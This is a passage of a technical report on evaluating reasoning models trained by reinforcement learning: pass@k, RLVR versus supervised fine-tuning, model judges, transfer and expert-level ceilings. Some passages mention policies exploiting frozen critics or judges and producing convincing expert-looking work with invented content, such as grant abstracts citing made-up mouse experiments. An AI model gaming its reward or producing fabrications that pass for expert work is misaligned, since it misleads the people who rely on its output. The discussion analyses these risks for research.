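To estimate pass@k, the developer samples n attempts, counts the c correct ones and computes

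pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k attempts contains no correct one. With 16 attempts, two of them correct, and k = 4, there are C(16, 4) = 1,820 possible choices, and C(14, 4) = 1,001 of them contain only failures. So pass@4 is 1 − 1,001 ÷ 1,820 = 0.45. The result is then averaged over all the problems.

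Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of a model's k attempts is correct, even if nobody could pick out that attempt in practice. RLVR's oracle scores above are its pass@16. RARO's pass@16 at 7B must be at least 68.4%, because a tournament can only return a correct answer if the policy has written one.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the starting model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to argue that RLVR adds no fundamentally new reasoning. RLVR models did better than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B base model beat its RLVR-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In their account, RLVR concentrates probability on solutions the base model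 could already find and loses some rarer ones.

With many attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by a lucky guess. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. They found at least one valid trace for 24 of the 25 problems solved by the base model, and for 23 of the 25 solved by the RLVR model. So luck does not explain the base model's successes, at least on that benchmark. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike RLVR, could add reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher, which matters for training on demonstrations.

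Replies soon showed that the pattern depends on the task and the model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that the curves for a 7B model and its base crossed on AIME, but a 32B model stayed ahead of its base throughout. On a logic puzzle that was probably rarer in pretraining data, both sizes solved problems that their base models could not solve.

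The number of problems a model solves can also stay the same while the set of problems it solves changes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems and found that some became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training should protect rare correct solutions as well as reinforce common ones. Some apparent changes will be due to chance, however. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts in a test, so the same model could fail on the problem in one test and solve it in the next.

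*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) is the most careful analysis. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang puts a confidence band around the whole curve of differences and counts a crossover only if the RLVR model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one. Of nine public RLVR models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after Yang corrected for testing several models. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence.

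The token limit alone could change whether the curves crossed. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of one base model's attempts were cut off, compared with 12.2% for its RLVR version, and the curves did not cross. With 32,000 tokens, few attempts were cut off and the curves clearly crossed. On 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit, two 1.5B models fell behind their base somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, but the results did not support a loss for two 7B models.

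Yang traced the real losses to the 2–3% of problems on which training had locked the model into one wrong answer. The effect of training was uneven. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after RLVR it solved one of them 105 times and the other zero times. A few such failures can outweigh many improvements when k is large. A problem with a 1% success rate already has a 92% chance of being solved in 256 attempts, so training can raise that chance by at most eight percentage points. If training cuts the success rate to 0.01%, the chance falls to 2.5%.

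Other work from 2026 does not settle the matter. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its evidence for sharpening decisive, but pass@64 fell only from 0.667 to 0.633, the equivalent of losing one problem out of 30. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) also argues for sharpening, although its model solved more problems in 256 attempts after training (96.9%) than before (94.5%). On the other side, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero early in training and clearly active by the end, but new features need not mean that the model can solve new problems.

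RLVR seems mainly to make models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. It also lets them solve some problems they couldn't before, so the claim that it can only sharpen existing abilities is too strong. But it makes them unable to solve some others, and the net losses are clearer in small models.

There is less evidence for training on demonstrations. In Yang's controlled runs on a 1.5B model, all four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts, while the SFT version stayed ahead up to 4,096. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used reinforcement learning on expert discussions, and its larger models kept a clear lead over their base models, but the test stopped at 16 attempts. Cai and colleagues do not report pass@k curves for RARO and its starting model, so it is not yet known which pattern RARO follows.

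A developer running this comparison should test both models on the same problems and give them enough tokens to finish. Yang's analysis shows that adding problems improves the test more than adding attempts per problem. Testing the starting model twice would show how many problems switch between solved and unsolved by chance.

### Judge work that no program can check

Most of these tests require scoring answers, and for poems or reports a model or people must do the scoring. In RARO's poetry test, GPT-5 both wrote the requests and judged the poems. It would be better to have people write the requests, or to use briefs from real clients, and to choose a judge that had no part in preparing the data or supplying the reward.

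The result also depends on whether the judge rates poems one at a time or compares them. GPT-5 gave the 7B model's poems an average of 77.3 out of 100 when it read them on their own, but they won only a quarter of their comparisons with the experts' poems. Someone who saw only the rating could easily think the model writes about as well as the experts.

Before trusting a model judge, a developer can test it on pairs of reports for which the correct verdict is known. The judge should rate two copies of the same report as equal, prefer a sound report to one with a premise removed, and give the same verdict when the order of a pair is reversed. Experts should also judge some of the real pairs. The developer should check the judge's agreement with them separately for each model under test, because a judge that agrees with experts on most writing may still overrate a model that has learned to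 produce what the judge favors.

In a human comparison, readers should see two answers in random order and the same format, without knowing where either came from, and should be able to declare a tie. Several readers should judge each pair to show the developer how much they disagree. For financial analysis, readers also need the underlying accounts, and they should mark factual errors separately from their preference, because they can prefer a fluent report that is wrong.

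Small differences take many comparisons to detect. If readers truly prefer one model 55% of the time, a developer needs about 780 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. With 256 pairs, the size of RARO's poetry test, the true preference rate would have to be about 59% for the same chance of detection.

Beating an SFT model shows that the new model writes better, but any difference in training could be the reason. To test whether reasoning helps, readers should compare answers that the same model wrote with and without its trace. A model trained to reason may do badly without a trace just because the format is unfamiliar, so it should also be compared with a model that went through the same training without traces, as in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments.

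## How far the reasoning carries over

A model that passes these tests can reason about new questions like those it trained on. Many developers need more. They may have demonstrations only for the easier cases or only in one subject, or they may want better answers than their experts wrote.

RARO's published results don't cover transfer to harder problems or other subjects. Cai and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, with its own settings, and tested it on held-out questions from the same dataset. They don't report how a model trained on DeepMath does at Countdown, or the reverse. When they write that RARO's performance generalises to tasks without a verifier, they mean that the method also worked on poetry when the model was trained on poems. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from SFT, or from reinforcement learning with a verifier or a reward model. Training with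 a critic could give different results.

### Changed instructions

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on text and image tasks. Models trained with SFT did well on problems like those in their training data but often failed when the instructions changed. Models that were then trained with reinforcement learning did better. If this held in general, it would be a reason to prefer methods like RARO to imitation, even where both score equally well on the training task.

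Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, used two puzzles to reproduce the failure and then look for its cause. In one, Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid but can't pull them back, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The training puzzles had one box on a 6 × 6 grid, and the model answered with "up", "down", "left" or "right". Some test puzzles renamed the moves as numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols and explained the new names in the prompt.

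The other puzzle, General Points, is similar to Countdown. The model has to make 24 from four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but some test prompts gave them a different value.

After SFT on moves alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none of those with renamed moves. To find out why, Lin and colleagues told the model to answer with numbers, while the game program still accepted only the old words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training.

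The remedy was to vary that part. In the new Sokoban data, each example used four random words for the four directions, and the prompt defined them. In General Points, the face cards took many different values. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the versions with renamed moves for Sokoban and over face cards worth 5 or 7 for General Points. The last row is for a model trained briefly with SFT on reasoning traces and then with reinforcement learning.

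| Training | Sokoban, ordinary | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, 10 × 10 grid and two boxes | Cards, ordinary | Cards, new face values | Cards, numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 24% | 2% | 0% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 88% | 9% | 78% | 71% | 3% | 1% |
| SFT on traces | 100% | 58% | 28% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 26% |
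| SFT on traces, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 93% | 84% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 67% | 10% | 93% | 84% | 69% | 22% |

Varying the prompts largely fixed the problem with changed instructions, even without reasoning traces. Developers can easily do the same by having a language model reword the fixed part of each question while keeping the expert's answer unchanged.

RARO's own Countdown data may have the same weakness. The target is 24 in every puzzle, so neither the policy nor the critic needs to use the target it is given. Testing the trained model on puzzles with a target of 30 would show whether it uses the target. Reinforcement learning seems to reduce this risk but not remove it, since the model in the last row still failed a third of the puzzles with renamed moves.

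### Harder problems

Varied prompts did not improve the success rate on the harder puzzles, and on the hardest Sokoban setting they cut it from 19% to 9%. Reasoning traces did help on the harder puzzles, raising the success rate from 2% to 80% when the cards used numbers from 14 to 19, which never appeared in training.

The gain was much smaller with a fifth card. Four numbers can form 7,680 expressions, counting every order, choice of the four operations and placement of parentheses (4! × 4³ × 5). Five numbers can form 430,080 (5! × 4⁴ × 14), 56 times as many. Larger numbers make the arithmetic less familiar without lengthening the search in this way, so a good result on one kind of harder problem is weak evidence about another.

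On these figures, SFT with traces and varied prompts beat reinforcement learning in every column. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results except with five cards, where reinforcement learning reached 37% and the best SFT model 23%.

However, the comparison favours SFT in some ways. The traces came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on each puzzle, and a program removed every trace that ended in a wrong answer. The SFT models therefore imitated a model that had already learned the puzzle from a verifier. Lin and colleagues also report results from the checkpoint with the best average score across the test settings, including the changed and harder ones. A developer who can't score harder problems couldn't choose a checkpoint this way.

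The Sokoban experiment may also have used a weak version of reinforcement learning. The paper's appendix describes a reward of 1 for matching the expert's move and 0 for any other, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. If so, a different move that solved the puzzle equally well would have earned only the formatting bonus. That would make the run a poor example of RLVR and closer to training from demonstrations. It transferred to renamed moves far better than SFT on the same kind of bare answers, but did no better on the hardest puzzles.

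This makes RARO's result on Countdown more interesting for a developer who has only answers and no traces. RARO's policy learned to search without example searches, and the traces that helped with harder puzzles here were those that contained a search. Whether RARO's search would extend to five numbers is unknown. This would be easy to test, because a program can generate the puzzles and check the answers. The model would probably need a larger reasoning budget, since its published search for a four-number puzzle was already long and repetitive.

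### Other subjects

Researchers also disagree about how well reasoning transfers between subjects. Earlier studies found that SFT on mathematics made models better at mathematics but did little for their performance on other tasks, and sometimes harmed it. Ren and colleagues got the same result when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,000 mathematics traces for one pass. The model became much better at mathematics, improved little on some coding and science tests, and became worse at following instructions.

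They then trained for eight passes instead of one. The table shows the 14B model's results outside mathematics at the end of training.

| Training data | Coding | Graduate-level science | Many academic subjects | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 44.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, with traces | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, same solutions without traces | 40.3% | 48.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
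| Countdown, with traces | 43.8% | 53.0% | 65.4% | 61.3% |

Training on mathematics traces raised the scores in every column, including by 17.6 points on coding and 19.2 on science. Training on the Countdown traces, which contain no science, raised the science score by 8.9 points. The most natural explanation is that the model learned to try approaches and check them, then applied this to knowledge it already had.

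Transfer still depended on how long the model trained, what it trained on and what it could do beforehand. More training helped only up to a point. When Ren and colleagues doubled the number of passes, doubled the learning rate and held that rate constant, scores fell outside mathematics and eventually on mathematics too. The subject of the traces also mattered. A model trained on 20,000 coding traces scored 66.9% on the coding test, compared with 55.1% after training on mathematics traces, but it did worse on AIME, at 60.3% against 66.0%. For a model meant for financial analysis, demonstrations from finance would probably help more than the same number from mathematics.

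The effect of model ability is harder to interpret. The 8B model gained only 1.9 points on coding from the mathematics traces, and the 1.7B model improved little or got worse on every benchmark. Yet InternLM2.5-20B, which started out weaker than both the 8B and 14B Qwen models, rose from 20.9% to 41.4% on the science test. Guessing would score about 25% on its four-option questions, so part of the gain probably came from giving answers that the scoring program could read.

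Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO using the same base model, questions and number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO depends heavily on its reward and settings.

These results show that the 2025 slogan is too broad. SFT can generalise when the demonstrations contain good reasoning, but in both replies, models trained on verifiable rewards produced that reasoning and an answer checker filtered it. Varied prompts were enough for SFT on bare answers to cope with changed instructions in Lin and colleagues' puzzles, but success still fell sharply on the harder puzzles. Neither reply tested whether SFT on bare answers carries over to other subjects.

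The likelihood rewards give some more direct evidence. Accuracy on TheoremQA rose from 41.4% to 55.4% after RLPR training, even though the training questions were non-mathematical. Wang and colleagues' large gains on grade-school mathematics after training on general questions are less clearly transfer, because large general collections often contain some mathematics. Both benchmarks also have short answers that a program can compare with a reference, unlike an analyst's report.

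### Between checkable and open-ended tasks

A developer who has a verifier for mathematics but wants a model that writes well could train it on mathematics, if the gains carry over to writing. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested for this transfer and also tested whether training on open-ended requests helps a model solve mathematics problems.

Yin and colleagues varied the training questions and the reward separately. Earlier comparisons had changed both at once, so they couldn't show which mattered. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions from competition mathematics, a collection of web questions on many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. Either a verifier or a reward model scored the answers, and the optimiser stayed the same. The reward model never saw a reference answer.

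In the table, the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard figures are win rates on chat requests, HumanEval tests coding, and the AIME figure is an average across the 2024 to 2026 competitions.

| Questions and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
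| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Half mathematics and half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 12.9% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on chat transferred well to mathematics. On MATH500, it produced 93% of the gain from training on mathematics, a difference well within sampling error. On the harder AIME problems, it produced 61%. Training on mathematics with a verifier also improved chat, producing 45% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard.

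The remaining gap on open-ended work depended on both the reward and the questions. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with math questions and 12.7 with web questions. Competition problems give a reward model little to score besides whether the answer is right. Training with a verifier on more questions didn't help. An earlier model trained this way on 46 times as many web questions scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

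The same pattern held for an 8B model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced an older Qwen model as the judge, all the scores fell, but chat training stayed ahead, at 21.9% on AlpacaEval against 8.9% for training on mathematics with a verifier. On MATH500, chat training reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%. Formatting errors were rare from the start, so better formatting doesn't explain the gains.

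Elicitation would explain why these gains came so quickly. With 1,000 chat requests, the model reached 76.4% on MATH500 and 83.5% on HumanEval, close to its scores with 5,000. Its AlpacaEval score kept rising with larger sets, from 34.8% to 61.2%, although those sets also meant more training steps. It seems that a base model needs only a little training to use the mathematics it has already learned, and that almost any sensible reward will do.

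That would also fit an apparently conflicting result. Thought Preference Optimization, which trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to think before answering user requests, made the model worse at mathematics. An instruction-tuned model has already made most of the easy improvements, so further training has less to add and is more likely to do harm. A developer starting from a finished chat model may not get the gains in the table.

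Yin and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a strong reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning. If the people or models that labelled its training pairs favoured right answers to mathematics problems, then the reward model has introduced checking into the training. Repeating the experiment with a reward model fitted only to preferences about writing would help test this explanation.

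Their SFT baselines did badly, but this is weak support for the old slogan because the baselines are probably a poor guide to what longer SFT would do. Three passes over 5,000 mathematics solutions lowered the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 65.8% and the graduate-level science score from 43.4% to 10.1%. Ren and colleagues found that performance often drops early in training on long traces and recovers later. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so a score of 10.1% suggests that many responses never reached a readable answer.

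A developer who has some questions with checkable answers can use both a verifier and a reward model. In Yin and colleagues' tests, training with the verifier on mathematics and then with the reward model on chat gave 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, both higher than either stage alone. The AlpacaEval score after both stages was 48.8%, lower than with chat training alone. Mixing mathematics and chat questions and using one reward model for both is simpler, and it kept most of the gains in each.

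These results concern only preference rewards and verifiers. A critic trained on expert essays might transfer less well to mathematics, because it learns to recognise experts' work in one field rather than learning from a broad set of preferences. The responses were also short, at most 3,072 tokens, and the models ran without a separate thinking stage.

### A reward that transfers is not yet a policy that transfers

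Part of the original appeal of inverse reinforcement learning was that a learned reward could train an agent in a new environment. Fanconi and colleagues report that the rewards R-AIRL learns transfer across tasks and models in most settings. They measure this by reranking, in which a critic trained on demonstrations from one dataset chooses among several answers to each question in another.

A developer with demonstrations in one subject may be able to use the critic to improve a model's answers in a second subject without collecting more demonstrations. But the policy that produces the candidate answers can already attempt the second task, so the critic only has to pick out the better ones, and it can do that without the policy learning anything.

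Training on the transferred reward would be much harder than using it to rank answers. When a critic ranks 16 answers, its mistakes lead to a few bad choices at most. In training, the policy keeps moving towards whatever scores highest, including answers that the critic overrates. The two uses can give very different results even without a change of task. R-AIRL's dense critic was good at choosing among a 7B model's traces, but training on its scores had left that model far below SFT.

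If a developer freezes the transferred critic, the policy can exploit it as it would any fixed judge. Continuing to train the critic would require demonstrations from the new task, which the developer hoped to do without. R-AIRL also relies on matching final answers, so its results don't show whether a critic of legal arguments could judge financial ones.

### Answers better than the demonstrators'

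Every demonstration in Countdown and DeepMath is correct, so RARO can't do better than its experts on those tasks. It could do better than them on poetry and most other tasks that lack a verifier. Whether training would encourage this depends on what the critic is rewarded for.

The critic earns its full reward for picking the expert's answer, even when the policy's is better. Consider a simplified critic that can see which answer is better but has no other clue about who wrote it. Its best strategy depends on how often the policy wins on quality. With the rewards used for mathematics (0.55 to the critic and 0.6 to the policy for a tie), the results are:

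| Pairs in which the policy's answer is better | Critic's best verdict | Critic's average reward | Policy's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | The better answer is the expert's | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 40% | The better answer is the expert's | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 50% | Tie | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 60% | The worse answer is the expert's | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 80% | The worse answer is the expert's | 0.80 | 0.20 |

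While the policy's answers are better than the expert's on fewer than half of the questions, a better answer gets a higher reward. This holds even when it is better than the expert's answer to that question, because the critic can't identify which questions are the exceptions. Once the policy's answers are better on more than half, a recognisably good answer is more likely to be the policy's, and a fully adapted critic penalises it. The policy then gets the highest reward by writing answers that are as good as the experts' on average and no better.

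The same limit applies when answers are either right or wrong. The share of questions that only the expert gets right, minus the share that only the policy gets right, equals the expert's accuracy minus the policy's. So once the policy is more accurate than the expert, treating the expert's answer as the correct one is wrong more often than right on the questions that only one of them gets right.

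A real critic may not adapt fully. It starts as an ordinary language model prompted to pick the better answer. This gives the policy an incentive to write answers the critic prefers, which could last for a while. The critic also shares its weights with the policy, so learning to call good answers bad might interfere with writing good ones. A developer could prolong the incentive by freezing the critic when the policy reaches the experts' level. But the updates that impose the ceiling also protect the reward from exploitation, so a frozen critic couldn't learn to catch new exploits.

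RARO's poems are still within that limit, since the 7B model won only 25% of its comparisons with the experts' poems. That win rate would place the model's average poem at about the 17th percentile of the experts' poems if the quality of both sets were normally distributed with the same spread and GPT-5 judged without error.

Having the critic pick the best of 16 poems gives some evidence about whether it could improve the policy further. If it could recognise poems that beat the expert's, the win rate should rise. For the 3B model, the rate rose from 17.2% to 21.9%, an increase of less than twice the sampling error. For the 7B model it didn't change, although GPT-5's average rating rose slightly, from 77.3 to 79.2. The critic doesn't seem to clearly prefer poems that are better than the experts'.

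A likelihood reward tends to hold a model to the level of its demonstrations, since reasoning that leads to a better answer usually makes the demonstrated one less likely. Delta learning avoids this limit by training on preference pairs in which both answers can be weaker than the model's own. Training with a reward model or judge doesn't require matching a demonstrator, so it is limited instead by the judge's ability to recognise better work. People can often recognise a better essay than they could write, so preferences are the more natural choice for a developer who wants a model to exceed the experts.

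Imitation can also beat individual experts by averaging out their mistakes. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A model that gives the most common expert answer would benefit in the same way, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most of the experts share.

### Learning from weaker teachers and easier problems

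The best-known evidence that a model can surpass its supervision comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. When training also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels, it reached about the level of GPT-3.5 on a set of language tasks, far above the model that supplied the labels. Gains were much smaller when the task was to predict which chatbot response people would prefer.

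This is encouraging for a developer with mediocre demonstrations and a capable model. The student already had much of the ability the labels were meant to teach, so it could learn the intended task without copying every mistake. But a critic trained to find any difference between the policy and the demonstrators would reward the policy for copying those mistakes too. Adversarial training could therefore do worse than plain SFT at surpassing a weak teacher, though this is a prediction from the objective and needs testing.

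Work on easy-to-hard generalisation supports a different use of the critic. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the easier levels of the MATH benchmark and used them to score solutions to the harder ones. This improved results on the harder problems without human supervision on them. Sun and colleagues argue that the ability to evaluate solutions carries over to harder problems better than the ability to produce them. If that holds more widely, a critic trained on cases that experts can handle might still be useful on somewhat harder ones. However, their reward models learned from correctness labels, while RARO's critic learns only to tell whether an expert or the model wrote an answer.

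The developer could easily test RARO directly by replacing DeepMath's answer key with answers from a model that gets about half of the problems right, training a 7B policy on them, and scoring it against the true answers. A 7B policy trained on correct demonstrations rose from 44.2% to 57.5%, so this one should have room to pass 50%. If it stalls near 50%, the accuracy of the demonstrations does limit the policy's accuracy. If it passes 50% and stays above it, either the critic isn't adapting fully or the policy is using knowledge that the critic doesn't penalise. Running SFT on the same flawed answers would show which method copies more of the mistakes.

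### Tasks that nobody can do or check

Some tasks are beyond any available expert, so nobody can write demonstrations for them. People may still be able to recognise a good answer, as with a proof that takes years to find but an afternoon to check. In that case, rewarding a policy for finding the answer, using a verifier or a panel of judges, is a better option than imitation.

If people can neither do the task nor check it, the developer has to train on easier work and rely on transfer. The usual way to estimate that transfer is to hold back the hardest problems that people can still check, train only on the easier ones, and measure how accuracy falls with difficulty. The resulting curve could mislead. In General Points, a developer who had tested only larger numbers would have seen 84% accuracy and expected good results, but a fifth card would have lowered accuracy to 29%. The test problems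 should therefore get harder in several different ways. Even then, the developer has to assume that the results carry over from the hardest problems people can check to those they can't.

The training signal makes this gap more worrying, because a policy that has learned to pass for an expert will keep producing expert-looking work after its reasoning becomes unreliable. The grant abstracts with invented mouse experiments are an example. A reader can catch this on easier tasks, but on tasks that nobody can check, the most convincing answers could be the wrong ones. Developers should therefore treat training from demonstrations as a way to extend work that people can still review.

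| Kind of generalisation | Best direct evidence | Best indirect evidence | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | None for a critic or a likelihood reward | Varied prompts raised SFT on bare answers from 0% to 88% on renamed Sokoban moves (Lin and colleagues) | Whether RARO's Countdown model can aim for a number other than 24 |
| Harder problems | RARO's policy learned to search from bare answers, but its test puzzles were no harder than its training puzzles | Traces raised success from 2% to 80% with larger numbers, but only from 0% to 26% with a fifth card | RARO on five numbers, or on problems harder than any demonstration |
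| Other subjects | RLPR, trained on non-mathematical questions with short answers, raised TheoremQA from 41.4% to 55.4% | SFT on mathematics traces raised coding by 17.6 points and science by 19.2 (Ren and colleagues) | Any transfer between tasks with RARO |
| Between checkable and open-ended tasks | With a preference reward, training on chat gave 93% of the MATH500 gain from training on mathematics (Yin and colleagues) | With a verifier, training on mathematics gave 45% of the AlpacaEval gain from training on chat | The same comparison with a critic and expert essays |
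| Learned reward on a new task | R-AIRL's critics improved reranking on new tasks and models in most settings (Fanconi and colleagues) | Reward models trained on easier MATH problems helped on harder ones | Critics of essays or reports on a new subject |
| Better than the demonstrators | RARO's 7B model won 25% of comparisons with expert poems, below the 50% that would mean parity (Cai and colleagues) | GPT-4 outperformed the weak model that labelled its training data | RARO with demonstrators less accurate than the policy could become |
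| Tasks nobody can do or check | None | Results on harder problems that people can still check | The step from the hardest checkable problem to the first uncheckable one |
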